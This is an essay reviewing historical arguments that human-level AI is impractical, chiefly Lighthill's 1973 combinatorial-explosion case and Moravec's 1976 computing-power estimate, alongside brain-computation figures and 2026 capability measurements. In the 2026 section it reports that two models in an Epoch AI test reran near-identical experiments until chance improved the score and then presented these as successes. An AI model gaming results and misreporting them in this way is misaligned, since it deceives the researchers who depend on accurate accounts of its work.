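# How well past arguments that human-level AI is physically impractical have held up

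## What these arguments claim and how to test them

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can. Some critics hold that it is impossible in principle. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program that manipulates symbols understands nothing, however well it answers questions, and the physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human thought involves something no computer can calculate. Others accept that human-level AI is possible but argue that it is impractical because it would need more computation, energy or money than anyone will have. The nine arguments below are of this second kind and date from 1973 to 2025.

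The difference matters because only an impracticality argument depends on quantities that change. The price of chips, for example, has no bearing on Searle's question of whether a program understands Chinese. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, leaves objections like Searle's out of its list *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, reasoning that systems with human-level output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The list does include "data hunger", the claim that training a system to human level with current methods will take more data than people can generate or acquire. This is an impracticality argument in which data is the scarce resource, so people can check it by measuring how much data is available.

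### A requirement, a supply and a wait

Most impracticality arguments share a skeleton. The critic estimates a requirement R, the amount of some resource that human-level AI needs. The critic then looks up the supply S, the amount available today at some price, and the time T that the supply takes to double. The supply has to double log₂(R/S) times before it reaches R, so

wait = T × log₂(R/S) years.

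In an invented example, a critic estimates that human-level AI needs 10¹⁸ operations per second (R). An affordable computer does 10¹⁵ (S), and affordable computers double in speed every two years. R/S is 1,000, which is about ten doublings, so the wait is 20 years. If the critic overestimated R by a factor of ten, the wait is shorter by about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years, which leaves a little over 13 years. If the critic overestimated R by a factor of 1,000, there is no wait.

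So even a tenfold error in R shifts the predicted date by less than seven years. Errors in T matter more when the gap is wide, because they multiply the whole wait. If the doubling time is four years instead of two, a 20-year wait becomes 40 years. If the doubling stops before the supply reaches R, the formula gives no date.

The formula also leaves out changes in spending and methods, and critics who hold these fixed usually don't state those assumptions. Supply depends on what people will pay. Someone who buys a thousand of those computers, and can make them work together, has 10¹⁸ operations per second today. The requirement can also fall through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach the same result with less computation. If such progress halves R every two years while the supply doubles every two years, the gap closes twice as fast and the wait drops to ten years.

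A critic's claim about how much computation human-level AI needs may refer to training, the computation used to make a model, or to inference, the computation used to run it afterwards. The two can differ by a factor of a billion. ResNet-152, a well-known image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. An estimate of how much computation a brain does each second is relevant to inference but provides little direct evidence about training.

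Some critics argue that R grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it can be solved in principle but the time or resources needed grow too fast as the problem gets bigger. If each extra element in a problem doubles R, it also adds one doubling period to the wait. At two years per doubling, 300 extra elements add 600 years, and physical limits would stop the doublings long before that. Faster computers are therefore nearly useless as a reply to this kind of argument, which depends on whether AI has to solve the whole problem.

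### Operations, watts and the heat of a lost bit

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so dividing a machine's watts by its FLOP/s gives the energy in joules that it uses for each operation.

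*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) responds to the physicist Lawrence Krauss's claim that matching a brain would take ten terawatts. It cites a graphics chip of the time, the Nvidia Titan X, which did 6.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s on 250 watts, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per FLOP. Enough of those chips to do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw about 40 kilowatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

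Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. To erase a bit of memory, a machine forces it into one particular state, whichever of its two states it was in before. Going from two possible states to one lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy by absorbing heat. At absolute temperature T, they must absorb at least kT ln 2. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who published it in 1961.

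Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the limit there is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Dividing 20 watts by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at body temperature gives about 7 × 10²¹, the most bits a 20-watt brain can erase in a second. Sandberg uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for that minimum, which is less than half the right value, and so arrives at a ceiling of 1.6 × 10²². This is a little over twice the correct ceiling, a difference that hardly matters at this level of precision.

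The brain probably computes far less than Landauer's principle would allow at its power consumption. Sandberg cites a simple model in which a neuron loses about one bit of information each time it fires. If 100 billion neurons fire about once a second, they lose 10¹¹ bits a second. Landauer's principle sets the minimum power for this at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, about eleven orders of magnitude less than the brain consumes. This is only one model, but a limit that high does little to narrow down how much the brain computes.

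This limit also doesn't determine how much energy an AI needs. It is lower for colder machines, and reversible computing could in principle avoid it by not erasing bits. More importantly, a machine may do the same task much more efficiently. In Sandberg's example, sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds.

### Why estimates of the brain's computation differ so much

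Many of the critics base R on the computing power needed to match the human brain, which nobody knows. The fullest survey is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. The estimates in its literature review range from around 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second.

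The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count signals. Neurons send electrical spikes to one another across junctions called synapses, so the method multiplies the number of neurons by synapses per neuron and spikes per second. Two estimates made this way differ by five orders of magnitude. In 1996 Robert Freitas assumed 10¹⁰ neurons, 10³ synapses each and 10 spikes a second, which gives 10¹⁴ bits a second. He then divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's word and got about 10¹² operations a second. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons, 5 × 10³ synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

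The larger differences come from how much biological detail people think matters. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per spike, to cover complicated effects in the branches where neurons receive signals, and reached 10¹⁹. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors and reached 10²¹, the same order of magnitude that the AI researcher Tim Dettmers reached in 2015 by a different method. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for several levels of detail in brain emulation, which means copying a brain's function by simulating its parts. Their most detailed level needs 10⁴³. The table applies some of these figures to the invented example above, where the supply is 10¹⁵ and doubles every two years.

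| What the estimator counts | Estimator | Operations per second | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes across synapses, low inputs | Freitas | 10¹² | none |
| Simple spiking neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ | 20 years |
| Spikes plus effects in the branches | Kurzweil | 10¹⁹ | 27 years |
| Proteins | Thagard | 10²¹ | 40 years |
| The chemistry of metabolism | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²⁵ | 66 years |
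| Single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10⁴³ | 186 years |

The bottom two rows are far above the Landauer ceiling of 7 × 10²¹. A 20-watt brain cannot be carrying out 10⁴³ irreversible operations a second, so that number has to be the price of simulating the brain's physics on a computer, which is a different thing from the amount of computing the brain does. (Simulating every molecule of a pocket calculator would also take a supercomputer.)

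Some estimates of the brain's computing power avoid the biological details. One method is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine already does and scale up, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did with the retina in 1988 to get 10¹⁴. Another is to measure communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ "traversed edges per second" (TEPS), roughly the number of links in a network along which a machine can send messages each second. Supercomputers have a fairly steady ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses to convert the range into about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This assumes that brains have the same ratio, though there is no obvious reason why they should.

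Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for matching the human brain's performance, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is an old one. Counting its bricks tells you a number that is enough, but the minimum could be lower. A critic who wants to show that human-level AI is impractical needs to know the minimum, and no estimate based on the brain provides it.

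These numbers are uncertain, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but at the time of the survey nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Sandberg remarks more bluntly that assuming a number of operations per second and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want".

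If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle to inference some time ago. In 2020 a $10,000 chip did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would have been enough with sufficient memory and the right software, but nobody had that software.

### What AI can do in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about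 every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour.

Finishing such tasks does not mean that AI can do every intellectual job that takes a person a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks have mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success, and that the right human comparison is a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design evaluations for its own researchers, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this too. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas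 a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below.

The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to real science, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol got 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 got no real improvement. Both reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the results as successes. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research and that progress has been exceptionally fast.

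People disagree about whether current AI is human-level, partly because they define the term differently. AI Impacts uses a strict definition, under which machines must do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. Current AI is well short of that. If the test is nearly all intellectual tasks, the answer depends on how much weight one gives to problems with checkable answers, where the models are very strong, and how much to ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. That result and METR's judgment tasks seem to me to be recent evidence against saying that AI has crossed the threshold.

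 Put plainly, both results count against saying that AI has already reached human level.

Forecasters are no closer to agreeing on how far off human-level AI is. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, answers with data from inside OpenAI and Google. In that data, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are 33 to 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

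### Two verdicts, and claims whose date has not come

A critic can start from true premises, such as the Landauer limit and the brain's 20 watts, and still make a false forecast by guessing R badly. A forecast can also come out right for the wrong reasons. Each case therefore needs separate verdicts on its premises and its conclusion. The verdict on the conclusion has to address what the critic actually claimed. Some critics were writing about brain emulation or superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and a chatbot's success does not refute a claim about either.

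Several of the conclusions concern dates decades ahead. If a critic said in 2015 that human-level AI would not arrive this century, its absence in 2026 barely supports the claim, since most people who disagreed would also have allowed more than eleven years. But the premises can be checked now. If the critic forecast S, we can compare the forecast with the record of chips and spending. If the critic said that a task needs R, and a machine does it with a thousandth of R, then R was too high, even if the date in the conclusion is still decades away. If AI does only part of what the critic had in mind, the evidence against R is weaker but still counts.

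Checking a forecast early is risky because the measurements may be too imprecise to judge it. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative, ten months before it was due. The statistical range around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model could have barely improved on its predecessor's roughly five hours or already far exceeded the forecast for the end of the year.

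## Lighthill, 1973: the number of possibilities grows too fast to search

In the early 1970s British researchers were asking the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, for increasing amounts of money for AI. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, also wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, turned to James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics famous for his work on fluids, who had no background in AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it in early 1973 with four replies, all of which are in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill may have been less independent than the council suggested. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, cites research by Jon Agar showing that the council gave him strong guidance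 about the findings it expected.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting or translate. Category C was computer modelling of the brain and nervous system. He thought both were respectable, if disappointing. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two, and it also included programs that played chess, answered questions in English or solved puzzles. This was the part of AI that aimed at general intelligence, and its record made him doubt that AI was a coherent field.

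Lighthill, a mathematician, identified one general cause of the disappointments as a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". He meant that the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows explosively with the number of pieces. Ten facts can be put in order in 3.6 million ways, and twenty in 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A program that tries every combination can therefore work in a small demonstration but be useless on larger problems.

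In 1973 the BBC televised a debate between Lighthill and three AI researchers. Its programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, described him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence with "even the very largest" computers, so his complaint was not that the computers of 1972 were too small.

### What Lighthill predicted

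Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000. Some scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He gave more weight to researchers who thought it "unrealistic to expect highly generalised systems" to learn and organise a large body of knowledge before the end of the century. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever".

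Lighthill set no date or upper limit for progress in computer chess. He reported that the best programs played like experienced amateurs at county clubs and that masters beat them easily. He added that nobody considered learning programs applicable to chess at the time. On robots, he reported that some of their builders saw negligible hope of approaching human hand-eye coordination.

Lighthill's main forecast was that AI would break apart as a field over the next 25 years. He expected automation and brain modelling to move closer to the industries and sciences they served, while category B lost prestige and then funding.

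### Counting the possibilities in chess

If a player has b choices at every turn and looks d turns ahead, the possible sequences of moves form a tree with b^d endings. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, had worked this out for chess long before Lighthill wrote. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. Shannon imagined a machine that examined one of these every microsecond, and calculated that it would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The right figure is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years, which makes the point even better.)

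Looking ahead one more turn multiplies the work by 30, so if computers double in speed every two years, it takes about ten years to gain one turn.

Shannon got around the problem by having the machine search only a few turns ahead and score the positions it reaches with a rough formula: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn, and small adjustments for things like weak pawns. The method assumes that the machine will always pick the move with the highest score and that its opponent will pick the reply with the lowest.

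Alpha-beta pruning then removes branches that cannot affect the choice. Shannon drew a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Suppose White checks all three replies to the first move and finds that the worst scores +1. White then tries the second move, and the first reply scores −7. White can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −7 and the first move guarantees +1. If the first reply to the third move scores −6, White can drop that move too. White finds the right move after examining five endings instead of nine.

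If the program looks at the best moves first and d is even, alpha-beta examines 2b^(d/2) − 1 endings instead of b^d. This roughly halves the exponent, so the program can look twice as far ahead for the same work. If it looks at moves in random order, the exponent falls only to about three quarters of d.

Learning can reduce the search in two ways. A program that has learned to score positions accurately can stop looking ahead sooner, which lowers d. One that has learned which moves are worth considering can ignore the rest, which lowers b. The table shows the effect on Shannon's imaginary machine, with 30 legal moves per turn.

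| Method | Endings, 8 turns ahead | Time | Endings, full game of 80 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search everything | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 7.6 days | 10¹¹⁸ |
| Alpha-beta, random order | about 7 × 10⁸ | 12 minutes | about 4 × 10⁸⁸ |
| Alpha-beta, best order | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 1.6 seconds | 2 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Search only 3 promising moves per turn | 6,561 | 0.007 seconds | 10³⁸ |

The top right figure is lower than Shannon's 10¹²⁰ because Shannon rounded 30 × 30 up to 1,000. Every number in the last column is still far too large to search. Pruning and good guesses slow the growth, but programs can play chess because they can stop after a few turns and judge the position. Unlike alpha-beta, the method in the bottom row may also miss the best move, which could be among the 27 that the program ignored.

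### "Recognized in AI from the beginning"

AI researchers already knew this, and several told Lighthill so. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, called the combinatorial explosion the only serious argument against category B. But in his reply he pointed out that researchers had understood for years that a program cannot search every path. They had therefore developed heuristics, rules of thumb that usually lead to a sensible result without an exhaustive search. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who mostly agreed with Lighthill, gave an everyday example in another reply: to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh, go first to London.

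Lighthill knew about heuristics but objected that people had to supply them, so the intelligence in the program was really human. He also doubted that they would be enough for a large body of knowledge. Sutherland thought that it didn't matter who supplied the heuristics if the aim was to understand how intelligence works, and he called Lighthill's doubt "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. But he conceded that no solution was in sight to the problem of making a program create its own. That concession is important because a program limited to hand-written rules needs a person to write new ones for every subject, which is roughly what Lighthill said was wrong with AI.

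Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, spent more of his reply criticizing Lighthill's categories and Lighthill's failure to consult the leading American researchers. He argued that calling robots the bridge between automation and brain science was like calling wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight. Aerodynamics is what connects those two fields, he said, and AI was trying to build the equivalent theory of intelligence. But he also listed the methods the field already had, including alpha-beta pruning, theorems about heuristic search, and programs that learned by adjusting their own parameters.

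The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy was blunter in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that Lighthill had treated the explosion of possibilities as a recent discovery, when researchers had known about it from the start and "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. McCarthy admitted that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. He also thought Lighthill was wrong to attribute all of a chess program's skill to the formula that scores positions, because experiments had shown that the choice of which moves to examine mattered more. In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for the televised debate, he wrote that programs lose "because they look at the wrong variations".

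McCarthy was not especially good at forecasting chess either. He bet £250 on the progress chess programs would make by 1978, and lost that year when the Scottish master David Levy, whom Lighthill had also consulted, beat the best program of the day. McCarthy also expected master-level play to require new ways of recognising patterns on the board, but the first program to beat a world champion did so largely by searching faster.

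### The effect on British funding

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to Bushell. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that the university's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. British AI recovered with the Alvey programme of 1983, the country's response to a large Japanese computing project.

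Lighthill's prediction that category B would lose its funding therefore came true in Britain, but he had helped to bring this about, so the prediction's success is weak evidence that he understood the science. Edinburgh's troubles also had other causes. Its researchers were already quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and the psychologist Richard Gregory had left in 1970. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another founder of the Edinburgh group, sided with Lighthill in print and moved to Sussex in 1974.

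Research continued even so. Geoffrey Hinton's doctoral thesis, which he finished in 1977 under Longuet-Higgins's supervision, described how a vision system can find the best consistent combination of many possible parts by gradually satisfying constraints, without checking every combination. Hinton became a leading figure in neural networks, the method behind most of the successes described below.

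### The record in chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁰ in three minutes. That is enough to search every line of play about seven turns ahead, or about fourteen with ideal alpha-beta pruning. Deep Blue fits Lighthill's description of a chess program rather well, because its designers, with help from grandmasters, supplied most of the judgment and the machine supplied the speed. He was wrong only if he thought this combination would not play much above county club standard.

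AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, fits his account less well. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice. By playing against itself, it trained a neural network to score positions and suggest promising moves. It then played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, winning 155 games and losing six. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. In 1972 Sutherland had seen no way to get a program to create its own heuristics, as AlphaZero did.

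The idea of a machine learning to play a game goes back at least to the early 1960s, when Michie built a matchbox machine that learned noughts and crosses, as Williams and colleagues describe. It needed one matchbox for each position. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10⁴³ positions, so a chess version would need far more matchboxes than anyone could build. A neural network avoids this problem by learning patterns that carry over to positions it has never seen.

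In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network to choose chess moves without searching ahead, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. But the network had learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had already analysed, so its training relied on a lot of search.

### Language and mathematics

Lighthill's strongest test case was a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that discussed coloured blocks on an imaginary table. He admired it but thought it could not be scaled up. A large computer was barely powerful enough for a slow conversation about blocks, and he argued that extending the method to wider subjects "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

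Language has even more possibilities than chess. If a program chooses each word from a list of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one and repeats, so it writes 100 words in about 100 steps without searching through the possible passages. Most of the difficulty has moved into training, which adjusts billions of numbers in the model to fit an enormous amount of human writing.

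Lighthill was partly right. He said that programs succeeded only when they used a great deal of human knowledge about their subject, and a language model uses more of it than anyone in 1972 could have typed in. But he was wrong to think this ruled out a general method, because the same kind of training works for law, cookery and programming without anyone writing rules for each.

Mathematics followed a similar course. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion quickly cancelled any gain from faster computers, which was true of programs that searched from axioms without guidance. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof used a neural network to decide which proof steps to try, and helped solve four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Models from OpenAI and DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language,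 and by 2026 AI systems were settling open research problems. These systems may try many lines of argument before one works, but they search only a tiny, well-chosen part of the tree of possible proofs.

The table compares some of Lighthill's other judgments with what happened.

| Task | Lighthill in 1972 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | "completely out of reach" | Machines were reading handwritten cheques for American banks in the 1990s |
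| Learning to recognise speech | Feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits | Dragon sold software for dictating ordinary continuous speech in 1997 |
| Machine translation | Poor prospects for a program versatile enough to sell | Google launched a free general translator in 2006 |
| Conversation on wide subjects | Possibly "out of practical reach" | OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 |
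| General-purpose problem solving | Unrealistic before 2000 | Nobody had built it by 2000 |

Lighthill's central forecast, in the last row, was right, and so was his rejection of the predictions of human-level machines in the 1980s. The forecast fails only if it is extended past 2000, which he declined to do but later readers often did. His reasoning has held up less well, because it doesn't depend on the date. If the combinatorial explosion blocked general systems with large stores of knowledge, it would still block them today, but current language models are such systems. The models that can finish a working week's worth of software work in METR's 2026 tests can also write essays and translate.

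The work needed for exhaustive search still grows exponentially. Nobody has proved the result of perfect play in chess from the starting position. Researchers have built complete tables for endings with up to seven pieces, and going from six pieces to seven increased the storage more than a hundredfold. Draughts is smaller, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and a Canadian team proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw, using pruning so that they examined only about 10¹⁴ positions. AI succeeded by avoiding exhaustive search and accepting answers that are usually good but not guaranteed. Formal proofs that a task is intractable, such as the one Van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024, make a stronger claim than Lighthill did.

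### General-purpose robots

Lighthill's pessimism has held up best for robots. He called the engineering needed for hand-eye coordination "repellingly formidable", even at a level an octopus could learn. Between 1973 and 1976 the Edinburgh group built Freddy II, which used a camera to find parts in a heap and assemble them into wooden toys. Freddy II was a considerable achievement, but it worked in the sort of small, simple world Lighthill had complained about.

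Robots now do well when their surroundings or tasks are limited enough. McCarthy's review gave driving a car in an uncontrolled environment as an example of a problem that would definitely need AI, and Waymo's taxis now carry passengers without a driver in several American cities. But these taxis only drive, and a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and do most of the chores would be closer to what Lighthill called a mirage.

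Companies are trying to build a general-purpose robot. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they didn't always succeed. 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, that October, but planned to have people steer it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was still in development and was not doing a material amount of work in the company's factories. Lighthill's forecast about general-purpose robots covered the twentieth century, and it has held for another 25 years.

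The combinatorial explosion is probably not the main reason, since modern robots don't search through every possible sequence of movements any more than language models search through every possible sentence. One commonly cited obstacle is a shortage of data. People had already written the trillions of words that language models learn from, but there was no comparable record of the forces and movements involved in tasks like folding laundry, so robotics companies pay people to operate robots by hand and train on the recordings. Robot hands that are strong, sensitive and durable are also expensive to make. Money and engineering might solve both problems, so they are much less discouraging than the one Lighthill described.

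## Moravec, 1976: computers are a million times too slow

Unlike Lighthill, Hans Moravec thought that AI needed bigger computers more than anything else. He was a graduate student at Stanford, trying to make a robot cart find its way with a television camera. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow to match a human brain. He thought this made human-level AI impractical at the time, but he expected the hardware to catch up in about ten years. Although he was an optimist, his argument has the same parts as the pessimists' arguments: how much computing power is needed, how much is available, and how long it will take to close the gap.

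Moravec concluded from evolution that intelligence was not especially hard to make, since octopuses, crows and whales all behave cleverly and their brains evolved largely separately. He thought AI lacked computing power in the way that early aircraft lacked engine power. With a weak steam engine, a designer has to get the aerodynamics nearly perfect, but with enough thrust "a shingle will fly", and the designer can refine the wings afterwards. More computing power would likewise let AI researchers try clumsy methods, see which ones worked and improve them.

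### Counting the work of the eye

Moravec's main estimate starts from vision, the part of the brain he knew best. The retina applies simple operations to an image, such as picking out edges. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as having a million points. The visual part of the cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he credited it with a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, which gives

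1,000 × 10 = 10,000 whole-image operations per second.

The standard computer in AI laboratories was the PDP-10, in its original KA model. It needed at least ten seconds to apply one carefully programmed operation to an image of 256 × 256 points. That is a sixteenth of a million points, so a full image would take 160 seconds. To keep up with the eye, a computer would have to be faster by a factor of

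10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec then divided by ten because a program may not need to apply every operation to every part of the image. That left 160,000, which he rounded to 100,000. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, as he noted two years later, so the whole brain comes to about a million PDP-10s.

This calculation assumes that the cortex does as much computation for its size as the retina, but nobody knew whether that was true. The result also depends on how people program the computer. Moravec estimated that the same work in interpreted Lisp, then the usual language of AI research, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines.

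### A second count, and the energy bill

He checked the result by a different route, defining computing power as the information in each change of a machine's state, divided by the time the change takes. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its power is

log₂(N) / t bits per second.

In a microsecond, a PDP-10 carries out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits, each microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. But the order of instructions often makes no difference to the result. If it never does, all 1,000,000! ways of ordering a second's worth of instructions count as one, and the figure falls to 8.5 million. Moravec rounded this up to 10 million to allow for data arriving from a disk. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand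 times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second.

The ratio is four million, which Moravec called about a million. Its agreement with the vision estimate is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Moravec himself pointed out, he compared everything the brain's wiring could do with only what the PDP-10's instructions allow. He calculated that if engineers could rewire a computer's 100,000 components for each new job, it would reach 10¹² bits per second, one-fortieth of the brain's rate.

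Moravec didn't think energy would be an obstacle. He took the least energy per bit to be kT, slightly more than Landauer's kT ln 2, and compared it with what brains and machines use. A brain had about 10⁻⁸ of the efficiency that physics allows, and a PDP-10, which drew 10 kilowatts, had 10⁻¹⁸. A million PDP-10s would have drawn ten gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. But a standard logic gate had an efficiency of 10⁻¹⁰, and the best new kind was about as efficient as a neuron. Most of the waste therefore came from the way engineers organised general-purpose computers, and they could reduce it. Moravec had even higher hopes for superconducting switches called Josephson junctions, with an efficiency of 5 × 10⁻⁵. In 1983 IBM gave up trying to build a computer out of them, but ordinary silicon kept improving.

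### Ten years to close the gap

Transistors cost $100 each in 1950. By 1976 a five-dollar calculator contained transistors that cost a twentieth of a cent each. Counting gains in speed and reliability, Moravec found that prices had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected them to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, because cheap processors were about to reach a mass market, and tenfold in the five after that. A thousand dollars bought the parts for a small computer that he considered somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. He expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a million of them in 1986. He also designed a network through which the processors could exchange messages.

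This forecast failed badly. Moravec (1998) recorded in *Power and Presence* that AI researchers in the late 1980s were using $10,000 workstations that did about a million instructions per second, no more than a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought the computing power of about a hundred PDP-10s, not a million. The hundredfold fall did not happen because computers in the 1980s doubled in power for their price about every 18 months, or tenfold in five years. His starting point was also too generous, because he had used bulk prices for processor boards and memory, and a researcher needs a complete computer.

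Researchers didn't benefit even from the progress that did occur. In the mid-1960s, American defence money gave them access to $10 million machines. Typical budgets per machine then fell to $1 million in the 1970s and $100,000 in the early 1980s, about as fast as computers got cheaper, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. A forecast based only on the price of computers doesn't account for these shrinking budgets.

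### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase.

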